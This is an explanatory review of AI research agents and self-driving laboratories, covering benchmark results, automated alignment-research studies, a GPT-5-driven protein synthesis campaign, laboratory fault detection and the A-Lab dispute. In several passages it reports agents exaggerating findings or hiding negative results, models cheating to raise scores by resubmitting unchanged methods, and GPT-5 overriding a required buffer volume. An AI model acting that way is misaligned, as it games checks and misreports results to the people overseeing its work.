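*ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covers ten fields, from astronomy to neuroscience. Each of its 40 tasks gives the agent a question, related papers and raw data, but hides the paper that answered the question. GPT-5.1 grades the agent's report against a checklist written by experts, and a score of 50 out of 100 means the report matches the hidden paper. Seven agents attempted every task, for 280 runs in total. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, did best with an average of 21.5. The others mostly used GPT-5.4,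 from March 2026, and scored lower.

Most of these failures involved an experimental design that differed from the paper's, evidence that did not match, or a missing central finding. Few runs produced nothing usable. On a task about estimating how accurately a quantum processor runs its circuits, the best agent found the main trend, that accuracy falls as circuits get deeper, but scored 27.45 and left out much of the further analysis and validation supporting the paper's estimates. The reports still looked good, and every agent scored above 70 for professionalism.

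These scores may be too harsh, because an experimental design can differ from the published one and still be valid. Wang and colleagues checked for this in FIRE-Bench and found that only 4.5% to 10.9% of the claims marked wrong were plausible alternative conclusions. Most of the rest contradicted the published finding or were unrelated to the question.

*NeuriCo* (2026) describes similar strengths and weaknesses in 180 runs on more than 60 machine-learning ideas over 20 weeks of a community competition. The agents were good at summarising literature, selecting data and analysing statistics, but could not judge the quality of research. They also reported null results honestly, whereas the agents in most AutoResearchEval runs exaggerated their findings or concealed negative results. Different models or the quotas set for the AutoResearchEval judge could explain the disagreement.

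NeuriCo works with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The software's page, ChicagoHAI's *NeuriCo*, lists creating missing resources and always proceeding as a feature. This must help runs finish, but it also removes a natural stopping point when a dataset is missing.

Kirgis and colleagues come closest to comparing individual skills with complete research in the same runs. They gave Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, the central questions of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional credit for GPUs. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both of its papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

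The agent's first ideas closely resembled those of the original authors. It tested them on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. It also sent drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds. They never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. In response, the agent added caveats and continued in the same direction, much like the agents in AutoResearchEval that recorded a flaw and kept the conclusion.

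Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in mid-2026, in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample. The graders had also already answered the question in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. That may have lowered the scores, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between a publishable paper and a score of 1 out of 6.

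### Where agents outperform experts

Also in August 2026, another group reported much better results with the same model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in documents. An agent proposed a training method, submitted the code to a monitor for approval, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate evaluator. It then started a fresh session with notes on what it had tried. Each team worked for up to 48 hours and proposed between 44 and 221 methods.

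Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. The evaluator took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it made no improvement on even one of them. It also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The best method for each behaviour closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a measure of success). For all ten behaviours, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so the gains did not come only from fitting the visible tests.

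For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop a method for the same benchmarks. The agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours on average. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents could do so dozens of times. The result is therefore at least as much evidence for the value of repeated feedback as for the quality of the agents' ideas.

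An earlier project with a similar structure had a similar outcome. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes nine agents working in parallel on a training method, where a score of 1 meant matching a model trained on correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

A newer model has also beaten experts at choosing experiments, a skill that seemed to be a weakness in FIRE-Bench and ResearchClawBench. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding. The model under test described experiments and interpreted the results, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. There were eight AI research tasks, and each run had up to 40 hours of computing on one GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task was the baseline.

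Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing each participant needed to reach a given score. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Of the 20 models tested, released between 2023 and 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier at 2.3, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' results, regardless of computing, doubled only about every 14.6 months.

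TasteVal's tasks were deliberately easy to verify and gave quick feedback. The model saw its validation score after each submission, and other language models inspected its instructions to the coding agent and the reports it got back. TasteVal therefore shows that a model can raise a known score with fewer experiments than an expert, but not whether it would have thought of the missing control in the medical experiment, where no score would have revealed the omission.

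### What separates the successes from the failures

Four explanations seem plausible: a stronger model, a shorter chain of steps, selection among many attempts, and a measurable target. The studies differ in several of these at once.

| Study | Main models | Trusted score during the work | Selection among attempts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trehan and Chopra | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | No | By people | 1 of 4 ideas became a paper |
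| Lu and colleagues | Models available by April 2025 | No | By people | 1 of 3 papers passed workshop review |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, o4-mini (2025) | No | None | Best average 46.7 out of 100 |
| *ResearchClawBench* | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 (early 2026) | No | None | Best average 21.5, where 50 matches the paper |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | No | None | Original authors rejected both papers |
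| Chen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | Yes | By benchmark score | Improvement on all 10 behaviours |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | Yes | Mainly by validation score | 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |

Stronger models help. Replacing o4-mini with GPT-5 in the same harness raised the FIRE-Bench score by six points. Papers by The AI Scientist also scored higher with an automated reviewer as the underlying models improved, although that reviewer accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected. Results from 2025 models are probably a poor guide to what agents can do now. But model strength cannot explain the whole pattern, because Claude Opus 4.8 produced both the rejected papers and the successful training methods.

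Total run length doesn't explain the difference either. Most FIRE-Bench runs finished within an hour, whereas Chen and colleagues' teams worked for up to two days and a TasteVal run could last five. The successful projects were long, but they consisted of many short chains of steps. Each training method or experiment soon received a score that did not depend on the agent's opinion of its own work, and a bad score meant losing only that attempt. In the medical task, by contrast, the missing control at the start spoiled everything that followed.

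Selection can make an unreliable process look reliable. Chen and colleagues' teams proposed an average of 166 methods for each behaviour. If only one method in fifty worked, and successes were independent, there would still be about a 97% chance that at least one of the 166 worked. But selection helps only if at least one attempt is good. On ResearchClawBench, choosing the best of the seven agents for each task in hindsight raises the average score only from 21.5 to about 25.

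A measurable target fits the pattern best, partly because it makes short chains and automatic selection possible. It also makes success easier, since a project that aims to raise a score succeeds by raising it, whether or not anyone understands why the method works. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that metrics often missed the purpose of the task and that models sometimes cheated blatantly to raise them. Chen and colleagues found and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 trajectories. In some of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, trying to get a higher score through random variation.

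None of these studies gave the same agent the same question both with and without a visible score. That experiment would separate the effect of the visible score from the effects of differences in model, field and standard of success.

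## Faults and silent failures in self-driving laboratories

Agents have done best on research projects where each attempt quickly gets a reliable score. A self-driving laboratory also scores every experiment, but its scores depend on pumps, pipettes, cameras and chemical samples, any of which can go wrong while the software keeps running normally.

### One trip around the loop

In February 2026, for example, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a campaign in which GPT-5 designed recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract of broken-up bacteria instead of in living cells (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). GPT-5's goal was to lower the cost per gram of protein. Each recipe combines the extract with DNA that encodes the protein and a selection of salts, sugars and other reagents.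 The test protein glows green, so its brightness shows how much a recipe has made.

The loop starts when software turns a design into machine instructions. GPT-5 wrote each design as a file describing a plate of 384 small wells, with 78 recipes in four copies each, plus controls and samples of known concentration. A schema checked the layout, reagents and volumes, and other software converted the file into robot commands. Requesting an unavailable reagent was a loud fault, because the schema rejected the design. A silent fault got through when GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. The plate ran with only glucose and ribose in its wells and made no protein.

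Next, robots dispense the liquids and move the plate. If an arm drops the plate, the run stops. If a reagent has started to form solids in its stock solution, the dispenser may deliver too little of it without raising an error. Timing can also go wrong silently. Most plates were meant to incubate for 20 hours, but some stayed in for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. GPT-5 did not receive the actual times until the fourth round, so before then a recipe could look better just because its plate had incubated longer.

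An instrument then measures the result. If a plate reader returns no data, the fault is obvious. A mistake in the samples of known concentration is silent, because it shifts every result on the plate in the same way, so the four copies of each recipe still agree.

Software has to interpret the measurement. It may reject a bad reading or turn it into a believable number, as the droplet program did when it recorded failed measurements as 180°. The dispute over the A-Lab, an automated laboratory for new materials, also concerns the interpretation of measurements.

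Finally, a model picks the next design. Poor reasoning in that choice is harder to catch than a recipe that the robots can't mix. Möller and colleagues cite a catalysis experiment from July 2026 in which a language model chose the recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The model also kept to a narrow group of recipes. Human experts explored more widely with the same budget of 160 experiments and found a more active catalyst.

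### How one bad reading steers later experiments

The statistical model in Bayesian optimisation is usually a Gaussian process. In the simplest case, with one almost noise-free reading, the prediction for a neighbouring recipe changes by ρ × (reading − expected value), where ρ is the correlation between the two recipes. Suppose the model's expected value is 80° for both recipes, and the software records a failed measurement of one as 180°. If ρ is 0.8, the prediction for the untested neighbour rises by 80°, to 160°.

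The loop is more likely to recover from a falsely good reading than from a falsely bad one. The optimiser follows up a falsely good reading with more experiments in the same region, and these will probably expose the error after a few wasted samples. But it avoids the region around a falsely bad reading, so the experiments that would correct the error may never happen.

A model can allow for noisy readings by giving each one less weight, which makes it slower to learn from the good ones.

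Language models that choose experiments directly may respond differently to bad data. Möller and colleagues cite a study by Gupta and colleagues in which randomly shuffling the measured results among the experiments left an agent's performance essentially unchanged. The agent was choosing from what it had learned in training. Data will hardly affect the performance of such an agent, whether the data are good or bad.

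### What the GPT-5 campaign achieved

The campaign ran for six months, in six rounds.

| Round | Plates | Different recipes | Main changes for this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 worked from general knowledge; staff changed reagent stocks |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 received the first results |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff began adding reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | New DNA design, better extract, internet and analysis tools, a rival's paper, more data about each run |
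| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Similar approach |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | New method of scoring GPT-5's designs |

The plates add up to 480, the total Smith and colleagues give for the six rounds. The recipes add up to 28,008, 1,519 short of the stated 29,527. The paper's discussion gives more than 580 plates and 36,000 recipes "in total". The extra hundred plates may include retests and work in other plate formats, but Smith and colleagues do not itemise them.

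The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, which another group set in 2025. It also made 27% more protein per litre.

In the early data, results from copies of the same recipe had a standard deviation of more than 40% of the mean, which GPT-5 criticised in its first notebook entries. Ginkgo's staff diluted some of the stock solutions so that a dispenser that moves droplets with sound could transfer them more accurately. They changed other stocks to stop solids from forming, and tested the new stocks by hand. The median variation on a plate fell to 17%.

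This must have made the results much more useful for choosing recipes. Suppose one recipe truly makes 20% more protein than another, and the laboratory compares the average of four copies of each. If the copies vary independently by 40%, the laboratory will rank the recipes in the wrong order about 24% of the time. If they vary by 17%, it will do so about 5% of the time.

Some recipes varied more than the median. Of the six finalists, the two that made the most protein in the 384-well plates had standard deviations of 53% and 74% of their means. The cheapest recipe made the least protein of the six in those plates, where GPT-5's designs were mainly tested. Its record came from a retest in 2-millilitre tubes, which let in more oxygen. Staff did the tube tests by hand, so the headline number depends on a manual step outside the automated loop.

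### How much of the result rests on the repairs?

The largest jump in performance came in round 3, when people had changed the DNA, the extract, the tools and the information all at once, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

According to the published costs, the record recipe cost about $1,283 per litre, $393 less than the rival's $1,676. Reagents other than extract and DNA account for only about $65 of that saving. The rest came from using less extract (25% of the volume instead of 30%) and less DNA (5 nanomolar instead of 8.7). Ginkgo's standard workflow added the same dose of both to every well, so GPT-5 did not choose the lower amounts.

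GPT-5 still had to find recipes that worked well at the lower doses, and the higher protein output contributed more than half as much to the result as the lower cost per litre did. But a better extract could also have raised the output. The obvious control would be to run the rival's recipe on Ginkgo's robots with Ginkgo's extract and DNA. The paper instead compares its results with the rival's published figures. Smith and colleagues also did not run a conventional optimiser alongside GPT-5.

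Some evidence suggests that GPT-5 contributed useful ideas. The best cost per gram fell in every round, including those with no major change to the materials. GPT-5 also suggested several of the rival's key ingredients before it had access to the rival's paper. The campaign is good evidence that GPT-5 can help run a productive search in a laboratory that people keep repairing, and weaker evidence about how it would do without those people.

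Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols, prepared the extract and stocks, and bought the new reagents. The paper credits eight people with loading and unloading the robots and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely.

Smith and colleagues report that only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. One was the plate with the conversion error. The other had too much liquid in its wells because GPT-5 had overridden a required buffer volume. The team found both flaws after running the plates, then tightened the schema to prevent the second kind. The count includes only flaws that people noticed. A plate that makes no protein is easy to notice, but a bug that changed one reagent by 20% would have looked like a slightly different recipe.

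### Programs that run without error and ruin the experiment

A reader who knows the biology can spot some mistakes in the robot's program. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies DNA, normally includes a control well with no DNA sample in it. If copies appear there, something has contaminated the reagents. If a robot uses the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then for the control, it will carry DNA into the control and make it useless. Every command in that program is valid, so a simulator will accept it.

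*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot that many academic laboratories use. The checker gives a language model the robot's program and 22 rules, such as using a fresh tip between a DNA sample and the control. The test set had 13 programs with one planted mistake each and 11 supposedly correct ones from Opentrons' tutorials and protocol library. Two of the tutorials contained a real mistake, reusing a tip while diluting a sample in stages.

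All five language models found all 13 planted mistakes, with or without the rules. With the rules, they wrongly flagged one to three of the nine sound programs. Without the rules, they wrongly flagged three to eight, and that many false alarms would make most of the models tiresome to use. Simple pattern-matching without a language model missed five faulty programs, mostly because finding the mistake required following the logic of the code. One program, for example, reused a tip because of a default setting inside a loop.

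This check uses few resources and happens before any sample is at risk. However, the benchmark covers only five kinds of experiment, and each planted mistake broke a rule the researchers had already written down. The false alarms the checker raised when it had no rules suggest that it would be much less useful for an unfamiliar experiment.

### Watching the pipette

A correct program can still fail if a tip is missing or does not release all its liquid. Expensive pipetting robots monitor the pressure in each tip, but the OT-2 has no pressure sensor. The second part of AEGIS instead uses a webcam to take four pictures of the tip during each transfer, and compares them with a statistical model of normal transfers. If the pictures look unusual, a vision-language model decides whether to pause the robot. A more expensive setting sends the pictures from every transfer after the first few to the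 vision-language model.

Setty and colleagues staged each fault in five live runs per setting.

| Staged fault | Liquid | Caught by the default setting | Caught when the vision-language model checked every transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested separately |
| Some liquid left in the tip | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Some liquid left in the tip | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
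| Some liquid left in the tip | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The near-total failure with water is a serious limitation because many laboratory liquids are transparent. Checking every transfer also did not help when the tip had drawn up no liquid. After dispensing, a tip that was never filled looks the same as one that emptied normally, and the vision-language model tended to classify it as the latter.

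In tests on recorded transfers, the statistical model caught 23 of 36 faults, including 8 of 12 with water, but it also flagged 6 of the 10 normal transfers. At that threshold, a flag carried almost no information about whether a transfer was faulty. The underlying scores were more useful, since a faulty transfer scored higher than a normal one about 80% of the time, but it was difficult to set a threshold that worked on a new plate. Air bubbles were the hardest fault to detect, and the model caught 1 of 6.

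When AEGIS caught a fault, the robot stopped an average of 13.3 seconds later. Collecting the pictures took 4 seconds, the vision-language model took 5.5 seconds, and the robot then had to reach a point in its program where it could pause. If the program uses one tip for several wells, the robot may contaminate the next well before it stops. In that case AEGIS is still a gate, but it only limits the damage.

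### Simulated failures

AEGIS had only a few dozen recorded transfers to learn from and test on, because staging failures on real equipment is slow. In *LabRobFail*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to generate more than 20,000 examples across more than 70 chemistry tasks. They shifted the robot arm's target, changed physical properties such as friction and viscosity, and skipped, reversed or altered steps. The resulting failures include dropped objects, incomplete movements and wrong reagents.

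They then trained a vision-language model on these simulated videos. In familiar settings, it judged whether a task had failed with 90.8% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for GPT-5.4 without special training. When both the objects and the scenes were new, its accuracy fell to 71.0%, and its accuracy at finding the moment of failure fell from 77.2% to 41.4%. A real laboratory would differ from the training data in more ways than these tests did, a gap Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

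They also used the model to correct two robot-control systems across eight combinations of system and task, with 25 attempts at each. Success rates rose by 4 to 16 percentage points, and total successes rose from 82 to 100 out of 200 attempts. Even with the corrections, half the attempts failed, and the robots closed a drying oven only 5 times out of 25.

LabRobFail mostly concerns mistakes that a camera could see. A degraded reagent or a badly calibrated instrument may not show up in the video, so even a perfect version of this detector would miss many of the silent faults in a chemistry campaign.

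### Restarting after a fault

When something stops a run, the laboratory has to decide whether to repeat the experiment, discard it or carry on. The reaction campaign of Möller and colleagues shows how a quick repair can make matters worse. Their robot measured yields by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which identifies molecules from the way atomic nuclei respond in a magnetic field. The product contained fluorine, so the instrument had to measure fluorine. But the operator's settings file did not specify this, so the robot used its default protocol, which measures hydrogen.

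The first run stopped with an error because the default protocol does not accept a measurement time of 1.64 seconds. The agent changed the time to 1.6 seconds, which the instrument would accept, and prepared to try again. That run would probably have finished and given a yield of zero, because it would have looked for a fluorine signal in a hydrogen spectrum. The operator noticed the wrong protocol in time. The agent corrected the protocol but kept the 1.6, and the operator had to explain that 1.64 seconds was right for the fluorine protocol. As with the agent that miscalculated weather-forecast errors, fixing only the visible symptom would have replaced a crash with a wrong result.

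Meanwhile, an old monitoring program had submitted a second run with the same invalid setting. The agent stopped the campaign, and a specialist agent added protection against duplicate submissions. It also changed the program so that failed runs no longer entered the optimiser's data or counted towards the target number of experiments.

These rules were useful later, when one run returned a plausible yield of 25% but the analysis software marked it as failed. The program withheld the yield from the optimiser and paused the campaign. The agent then asked the operator whether to discard the run, accept it after an expert had looked at the spectrum, or repeat the same recipe. The operator chose to repeat the recipe, and the program would use the new result only if it passed.

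The campaign also had a rule to stop after five zero yields in a row, since a long run of zeros might mean a broken instrument. The rule's usefulness depends on how common real zeros are. The agent's campaign had only two in 23 valid experiments, so five in a row would have been very suspicious. An earlier human-directed campaign on the same reaction had 27 in 50. If those had occurred in random order, there would have been about a two-in-three chance of at least one run of five, even with working equipment. The rule also would not catch a single false zero or an instrument that reads 10% low.

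The droplet campaign never tested its new retry rule, because no measurement failed after the agent introduced it. Retrying would help with a passing disturbance, but probably not with a backlight that stayed misplaced. The experimentalist found that fault, and nobody told the agent about it during the campaign. Möller and colleagues conclude that agents need access to camera images and the state of the equipment, since an agent cannot tell from a missing number alone why it is missing.

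### Recovery by remote control

Some faults require physical intervention. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested whether people could fix such faults remotely by steering a robot arm with a 3D mouse while watching through cameras. They staged three kinds of fault: a process interruption, in which the robot stopped halfway through moving a vial; an initialisation error, in which a vial holder was missing at the start; and an escalated fault, in which the robot had dropped a vial and the operator had to tilt the arm to pick it up.

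Six people with little experience of remote control made 86 recovery attempts. They succeeded 70.5% of the time when one knob controlled every movement, and 80.4% when separate buttons controlled some of the rotations. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance, though the second method was also about 26 seconds faster. The failures included collisions and robot arms stretched too far, so a recovery attempt can cause a new fault. Practice helped in a separate aiming task, where eight people succeeded less than half the time on their first two attempts but all succeeded on the sixth.

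This is a realistic way to keep a laboratory running overnight without a person on site, and it could keep people away from dangerous materials. It helps only once someone knows there is a fault. Wu and colleagues did not test automatic diagnosis, and they measured success by whether the operator completed the physical task. In a real experiment, an operator could put a dropped vial back in its holder without knowing whether the sample was still usable. If the loop simply resumed, a fault that had been noticed might still lead to a silent failure.

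### How long can a laboratory run alone?

*Performance Metrics to Unleash the Power of Self-Driving Labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) proposed operating lifetime as one of several standard measures for these systems. The unassisted lifetime is how long a platform can run without anyone intervening. The assisted lifetime is how long it can run if people do routine work such as refilling reagents. For both, the paper distinguishes the lifetime a team has demonstrated from the one the platform could reach in theory. A platform that needs fresh reagents every two days, but could otherwise run for a month, would have an unassisted lifetime of two days and an assisted lifetime of a month.

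Without these figures, readers can learn little about a laboratory's autonomy from a statement that it "ran for six months". The figures are hard to find, even for prominent campaigns. Smith and colleagues count plates, recipes and months, but do not report how long the robots ran between interventions or how many interventions there were. They describe human involvement as "primarily limited" to preparing, loading and unloading materials.

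Möller and colleagues do not report a lifetime under either name, but they give enough detail for a rough estimate. Their reaction campaign lasted 5 days and 8 hours, and the robot was in use for 34 of those 128 hours. Most of the rest was nights and a 45-hour stop for hardware preparation. In one stretch, the system completed seven valid experiments and then paused itself on the eighth, the run with the doubtful 25% yield. Each experiment took a little over an hour, so the system ran unassisted for perhaps eight to ten hours. The operator sent 69 messages during the campaign, but many were questions or requests for plots, so the total is not a count of interventions.

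Lifetime also does not measure data quality. A laboratory with a shifted backlight or a faulty calibration could run for weeks and earn an excellent score. A more informative report would include the number of invalid results alongside the hours. In the reaction campaign, analytical failures affected three of 26 runs, or about one in nine. This is a minimum, because it includes only the failures that the software or the operator noticed.

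## The A-Lab: one autonomous campaign, from prediction to correction

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California uses robots to turn mixed powders into inorganic crystals such as oxides and phosphates. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that in 17 days the lab made 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted. After a dispute about whether the products were new and whether the A-Lab had identified them correctly, *Nature* published a correction in January 2026 that changed the count to 36 of 57 and the title to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Few autonomous campaigns have been examined so closely in public, so it is possible to identify which stages the disputed results came from.

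### From a database to a furnace

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted crystals. Its calculations estimate whether a compound is stable, meaning it could not release energy by breaking down into other compounds. Szymanski and colleagues kept predicted compounds that were stable or very nearly so and had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of crystal structures from experiments. They also removed compositions that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 papers. Of the 432 remaining candidates, 146 were predicted to be stable in air, and from those the team chose targets whose ingredients it could easily get.

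For each target, a model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes, based on the ingredients chemists had used to make similar materials. A second model proposed a temperature for each recipe, but the A-Lab used the average of these temperatures so that all the recipes for a target could share a furnace.

Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and small ceramic balls, dried the slurry and loaded it into a furnace, which held it at full temperature for four hours. Another robot arm moved the cooled product to a station where a shaker ground it into powder, then loaded the powder into an X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan. If software estimated that the target made up more than half of the powder, the A-Lab moved on to other targets.

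When a recipe failed, an active-learning program used the failed attempts to choose another. It identified which pairs of ingredients had reacted and what they had formed, then searched for ingredients that would avoid intermediate compounds with very little energy left to release by turning into the target. Some recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉, for example, first produced two such compounds. A route through a different intermediate increased the yield by about 70%.

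### What a diffraction pattern can identify

The decision to stop or try again depended on powder X-ray diffraction. The regularly spaced atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays strongly at some angles and hardly at all at others, so a graph of intensity against angle has sharp peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the distances between atoms, and their heights depend on which elements sit where. The pattern therefore helps identify a crystal, but two different crystals can have almost the same pattern, and a mixture produces several overlapping patterns.

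The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so it simulated them from the predicted structures. A neural network compared each new measurement with the simulated target and with known compounds of the same elements, and identified the crystals present. A second program checked the result by Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the pattern those crystals should produce, then adjusts quantities such as the atomic spacing and the amount of each crystal to fit the measured pattern as closely as possible.

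Refinement returns a best fit even when the list of crystals is wrong. It usually scales the percentages of the listed crystals to total 100, so leaving an unreacted ingredient off the list makes the target look more abundant than it is.

Atomic disorder causes a different problem. Suppose magnesium and nickel can occupy the same kinds of position in a crystal. In an ordered crystal, each metal has its own places in a repeating arrangement, while in a disordered one, either metal may occupy any of the positions in the same regular grid. Ordering often adds small peaks to the X-ray diffraction pattern or changes the heights of existing ones. But if two elements have similar numbers of electrons, they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered patterns are nearly identical.

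Disorder is very common in real materials but hard to calculate, because the usual methods cannot put a fraction of an atom at a position. The Materials Project therefore lists only ordered structures.

### The critics' case

Within days of publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, argued publicly that some of the A-Lab's fits looked nothing like the data, VentureBeat reported in *AI meets materials science*. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others for a fuller analysis. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024), concluded that the campaign had produced no new materials.

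Leeman and colleagues looked at 43 compounds, the original 41 plus two that the Berkeley team had obtained by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. In seven cases, the compound made up less than half of the sample. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the other 36.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
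| Very poor fit to the measured pattern | 18 |
| The structure in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| The compound was already in the ICSD | 3 |

The only compound with none of these problems was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the one whose recipe the A-Lab had improved by learning from its failures.

In one poor fit, for Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the A-Lab's calculated pattern left many significant peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious peaks with two known barium compounds and two of the starting powders, which suggests that the ingredients had only partly reacted.

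Mg₃NiO₄ shows the problem with disorder. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel occupy separate sites, which should produce a peak near 21°, but the measured pattern lacks this peak. The pattern matches a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for many years. The Berkeley team's fit also used a structure file with the metals mixed at random.

In other cases, the X-ray data could not distinguish the claimed compound from a known one. Five of the claimed compounds were ordered versions of lead antimony oxides that chemists had reported in disordered form in the 1980s. In one of them, the elements that should be ordered are tin and antimony, which are nearly indistinguishable by X-ray because they are neighbours in the periodic table. Another target, CaNi(PO₃)₄, should have almost the same X-ray pattern as Ni₂(PO₃)₄, a known compound with no calcium.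 Leeman and colleagues argue that when a known material explains the data equally well, nobody should claim a new one without further evidence, such as a measurement of the sample's composition.

They did not have the raw data, so they reconstructed the patterns from published graphs, and they say their own fits are not definitive. They also did not publish an alternative fit for every compound. But the argument about order depends much less on the quality of their fits, because it concerns evidence that the original paper should have supplied.

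Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World (2024) that the A-Lab's approach deserved publication, but that many of the patterns from supposedly different products were identical. She thought the A-Lab had made several variants of the same compound and mistaken each new composition for a new material.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he argued confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World, he wrote that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement" but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a fair defence of the A-Lab as an engineering demonstration, but it does little to support the claim of 41 novel compounds, which needed correct identifications whether a person or a machine made them.

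Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, reports that the team also said "novel" had meant missing from its databases, which were not exhaustive. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues formally acknowledge that the claims of novelty were open to misinterpretation, and say that the materials were new to the platform but not necessarily to science.

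The team also reanalysed the patterns by hand, this time checking whether any known crystal other than the target could explain each one, the kind of test the critics had called for. Outside reviewers assessed the results. The new analysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found four inconclusive. The team dropped another compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had mistakenly been in the training data. Leeman and colleagues had already pointed out that chemists reported the same composition in 1970.

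| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Targets attempted | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | None reported | 4 |
| Recipes tested | 355 | 353 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% | 30% |
| Meaning of "new" | Novel compounds | New to the platform |

Dairaghi's 12% misattribution rate matches the five compounds removed from the original 41. But one of those five was removed because of the training data, and the other four were labelled "inconclusive", which does not mean that the A-Lab was wrong about them. The critique and the correction both refer to 36 compounds, but this is a coincidence. The critique's 36 include the two that needed human help and exclude those that made up less than half of their samples.

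In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues largely concede the critics' point about novelty, but the two sides' published positions still differ on what the A-Lab made. Leeman and colleagues believe that it misidentified the large majority of its products. Szymanski and colleagues report that for all 36 confirmed compounds, only a fit that includes the target is satisfactory. Their new analysis used the original measurements and was independently reviewed, so it is probably better evidence than the critics' fits to reconstructed graphs. The critique, published almost two years earlier, does not address the new analysis.

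The remaining disagreement about disorder is partly about how to define a successful synthesis. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it yields either the ordered target or a partly disordered version. Mg₃NiO₄ therefore still qualifies, and the paper still lists it as one of the two compounds made with human help. The critics consider it a known material and say the predicted crystal has yet to be made. The corrected claim is reasonable if it is only about making a chosen composition, but it gives little support to the idea that the predicted ordered crystals exist.

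### How much retrying helped

Only 30% of the 353 recipes in the corrected count worked. The A-Lab still made 36 compounds, 63% of its targets, because it tried about six recipes per target on average. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 compounds, and recipes from the active-learning program produced the other six.

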